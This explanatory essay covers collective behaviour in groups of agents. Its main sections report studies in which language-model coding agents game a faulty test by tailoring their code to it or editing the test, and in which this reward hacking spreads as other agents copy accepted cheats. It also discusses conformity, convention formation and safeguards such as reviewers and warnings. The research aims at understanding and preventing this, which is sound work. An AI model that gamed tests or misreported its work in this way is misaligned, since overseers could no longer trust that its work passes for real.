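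As app use rose, drivers at first used a slightly wider variety of roads. Variety fell beyond 25–50% adoption, and at full adoption drivers used 4–14% fewer roads than with no app. In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions usually fell as the first drivers adopted an app, but the benefit often shrank or disappeared as more joined. With everyone using Google Maps or TomTom, emissions in Milan were still about 20% lower than with no app. In Rome, where the apps sent drivers to main roads that were already busy, emissions were up to 9% higher.

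These simulations can't show oscillations because they had no feedback. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes based on typical traffic, so the apps' advice didn't respond to the jams it caused. With live data, an app could send drivers elsewhere, which could relieve the crowding or, if too many drivers responded at once, start the switching in Bianchin and Pasqualetti's model.

Live routing can also do a lot of good. Li, McAfee and colleagues, most of them at Google, simulated Salt Lake City and estimated that Google Maps saved its users an average of 6.5% of their travel time, though they used traffic conditions from the Covid-19 pandemic. Google Research later ran an experiment on real roads in ten large American cities, changing the Google Maps algorithm to steer some trips away from selected congested stretches and onto routes that took a similar time. Redirecting even a small fraction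 of trips measurably increased driving speeds. The redirected drivers lost little or no time, but there would have been no reason to redirect them if the only goal were to give each driver the fastest route.

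## Groups of AI agents that copy one another

AI agents that work in teams can often read one another's work, so one agent can copy a method, good or bad, directly from another, whereas drivers who use a navigation app affect one another only through traffic. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how readily cheating spreads this way. The paper reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, and Vaid recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. Each agent was one session of a language model, usually OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid repeated the main tests with five other frontier models.

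### A test that honest code could not pass

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Honest agents submitted correct code that failed, or reported the fault. Agents cheated if they tailored their code to the faulty test or altered the test.

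Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, which was labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some problems may make all agents more likely to cheat, which could explain part of that gap. Vaid therefore also controlled how many accepted cheats appeared in the record. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

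| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row seems to come from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents who saw neither the sentence nor any teammate's code.

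Nobody retrained the agents, so their behaviour changed only because of what they had read. The change could continue after the task ended. When agents were given a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

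Copying isn't inevitable, though. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

### From neighbour to neighbour

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others were planted to be always honest. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

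Not all of this cheating was copying. Each network had 191 agents that were free to choose, so the 11% that cheated were about 21 agents, but only six could have seen the planted cheat by then. The others may have cheated because they saw honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even those next to the planted cheater.

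There is some evidence that this spread also happens outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which agents seem to have picked up bad behaviour from one another's messages, though they may already have been inclined to it.

### When cheating dies out and when it grows

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, worked out when copied cheating should grow. Suppose a small fraction x of the code that passes the tests is cheating, and each new agent reads k examples of passing code. Its chance of seeing a cheat is about kx. If it copies a cheat it has seen with probability θ, and otherwise solves the problem honestly with probability u, cheats make up about kθx/u of the next round's passing code. Each round therefore multiplies the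 fraction by

R = kθ / u

Cheating dies out if R is below 1 and grows if it is above, so R acts as a loop gain. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, R is about 0.6 on a task that 80% of agents can solve honestly. On a task that only 25% can solve, R is 2, and the fraction of cheats at first doubles every round. The agents are equally willing to cheat in both cases, but on the harder task there is less honest work to dilute the cheats. (On Vaid's problems, no honest code passed at all.)

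Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small models to cheat, then gave their code to a chain of other models. Each agent in the chain read the previous agent's passing code. On the full range of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, some chains went on cheating after the original cheater had left, and in one set of Gemini 3.1 Pro chains cheating became much more common. The comments justifying the cheat also became more frequent and more persuasive along the chain.

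### Conventions that no agent seemed to prefer

Agents have a reason to copy a cheat that passes the tests, because it brings a kind of reward. They can also converge when no option is better than another. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 copies of a language model play the naming game. In each game, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. According to the prompt, they gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt shows each agent only its own last five games and doesn't mention that it belongs to a group.

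Groups of all four models tested came to use a single letter, although the game doesn't reward agreement across the whole group. Three of the models took about 15 rounds or fewer. The points give each agent a reason to match its partner, but they exist only in the prompt, and no training takes place.

Groups settled on some letters much more often than chance would explain, even when agents had no initial preference. When Llama 3.1 70B had to choose between Q and M, agents with no history picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from half. By their third game they picked it 56% of the time. After that, M appeared more often in agents' successful games, which reinforced the preference.

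The bias arose because agents favoured M over Q after equivalent experiences. An agent that had played M when its partner played Q, and then Q when its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Single agents therefore had the bias, but a test of their first choice couldn't reveal it.

Tests of single agents can help predict how groups of them will behave. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) measured how likely one agent was to share a post when different numbers of the accounts it followed had already shared it. Those measurements predicted whether posts would spread through whole networks and how many initial sharers that would take.

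Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models' training data may have included the naming game. That could explain why groups agree, but it explains less well why they settle on one meaningless name over another. Ashery and colleagues found similar biases when they used random strings of characters instead of letters.

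They also tested how firmly a group holds to its convention by adding agents that always played the alternative. The share of such agents needed to convert everyone depended on the model and on which name the group had adopted. It could be as low as 2% for Llama 3 70B, or one agent in a group of 48, and as high as 67%, a majority of the group, for Llama 2 70B. In experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

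### Following the majority without any points

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, removed the points and the memory as well. One at a time, each of 50 copies of a model saw which of two opinions every other agent supported, then stated its own. If m is the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, the chance that an agent chose A closely followed the formula

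P(A) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and h is the model's own preference. Suppose the model has no preference and all the agents choose again at once. The new m is tanh(βm) on average, which is roughly βm when m is small, so the threshold is β = 1. If 55% of the agents start on one side, a β of 0.8 shrinks that share to 54%, then 53%, and eventually 50%. A β of 1.5 raises it to 57%, 61% and then 66%, and it settles at 93%.

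Unlike trend-followers, these agents respond to the size of the majority rather than its growth, so they keep supporting it after everyone has stopped changing sides. In the small model of traders, they correspond to K = 1 − β, which is negative when β is above 1. Their own choices push the group away from an even split, and it gets stuck near one extreme instead of swinging back and forth.

The group can even get stuck on the opinion its members like less. With β at 2, this is possible if their preference for the other opinion is weaker than the influence of a 27-point majority. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of about 100 pairs of opinions met this condition. One pair was whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex. For this pair, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50. The group switched to the other opinion and kept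 it after the researchers removed those agents. On renewable energy, adding even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

De Marzo and colleagues call such outcomes misaligned, but the agents only stated opinions, some on harmless questions such as cats or dogs. An agent with a task to complete has information besides other agents' opinions.

### Why a price discourages copying

When many investors buy a share, its price rises, which gives the next investor a reason not to copy them. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either £1 or nothing, with equal probability, and each investor gets a private hint that is right two times in three. The first two investors get good hints and buy. Anyone who infers the hints from these purchases now puts the chance of £1 at 80%, so the price rises to 80p. The third investor gets a bad hint, which lowers their estimate of the share's value to 67p. This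 is below the price, so they sell, and the sale reveals the bad hint to other investors.

Now suppose the three are choosing between two restaurants with identical prices. The first two people choose the same one. The third has a hint in favour of the other restaurant, but still thinks there is a 67% chance that the first two chose the better one, and so follows them. Nobody who comes later can learn from the third person's hint, so a queue that began with two guesses, right or wrong, can keep growing.

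Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, proved that price changes prevent herding in simple cases like this one, though herding can return when traders are also unsure whether anything has happened to the share's value. Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider tested the theory online with more than 6,400 people in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*. A flexible price did prevent herding, but it rarely reached fundamental value, because some participants traded against the crowd. Price changes restrain only traders who compare the price with an estimate of value. Trend-followers don't make that comparison, so bubbles can still form in a market with prices.

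An AI agent faces no extra penalty for copying a popular choice. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated Salganik and colleagues' music experiment with 13 language models, which read song lyrics and made recommendations. Seeing earlier recommendations moved the agents' choices away from those of independent agents, on average, four to nine times as much as it had moved people's. In 15 of the 16 groups of people, later downloads came closer to the choices of people who chose independently. The models' later recommendations did not consistently do the same, and when songs were listed in order of popularity, the average shift towards independent choices was close to zero.

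The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to different songs and each group of agents came from a single model. Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models herded less, but De Marzo and colleagues report that more advanced models follow majorities more closely. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement, since Hashemi and colleagues' agents could judge the lyrics for themselves and De Marzo and colleagues' agents had little besides the majority to go on.

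### What could stand in for value traders

A value trader expects to profit from correcting a price. In Vaid's teams, however, agents who wrote correct code had it rejected, and they gained nothing by pointing out that a teammate had cheated, so whoever runs such a team has to supply the correction.

Rejecting the cheats, an obvious way to do this, gave limited protection. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of these cheats in the record also cheated. Unlike a value trader's sale, which changes the price everyone else faces, a rejection changed only the cheat's label, and other agents could still see a method that worked.

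The table shows the share of agents that cheated with and without other safeguards. The rows come from different experiments, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Safeguard | Without it | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| One warning from an honest teammate, before any acceptance | 76% | 15% |
| Two such warnings | 76% | 3% |
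| Warnings from honest agents in networks of 256 | 30% | 12% |

Warnings worked best if they came early. After one warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one that the record already listed as accepted. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only once it has passed hidden tests. That would probably help, since the accepted label encouraged so much copying, but none of the experiments tried it or tried deleting rejected cheats before other agents could read them.

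Hu and colleagues tested separate AI checkers that sent rejected work back for another attempt. Every checker reduced the number of cheats in the finished work, and several almost eliminated them. Asking agents to review their own code also helped, but most of the models still cheated sometimes. The checkers did worse when they could see that the code had passed the original, flawed tests. A checker is most useful when it doesn't rely on the evidence that misled the other agents, and language models that make correlated errors may not be independent enough to check one another.

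Even the best checkers rejected some honest solutions, which reduces both the amount of work that gets done and the checkers' effect on the spread of cheating. If a checker passes a fraction a of the cheats and a fraction b of the honest solutions, it multiplies R by a/b. For example, passing a fifth of the cheats and four-fifths of the honest solutions reduces an R of 2 to 0.5, so cheating halves each round instead of doubling. A checker that passes half of each leaves R at 2.
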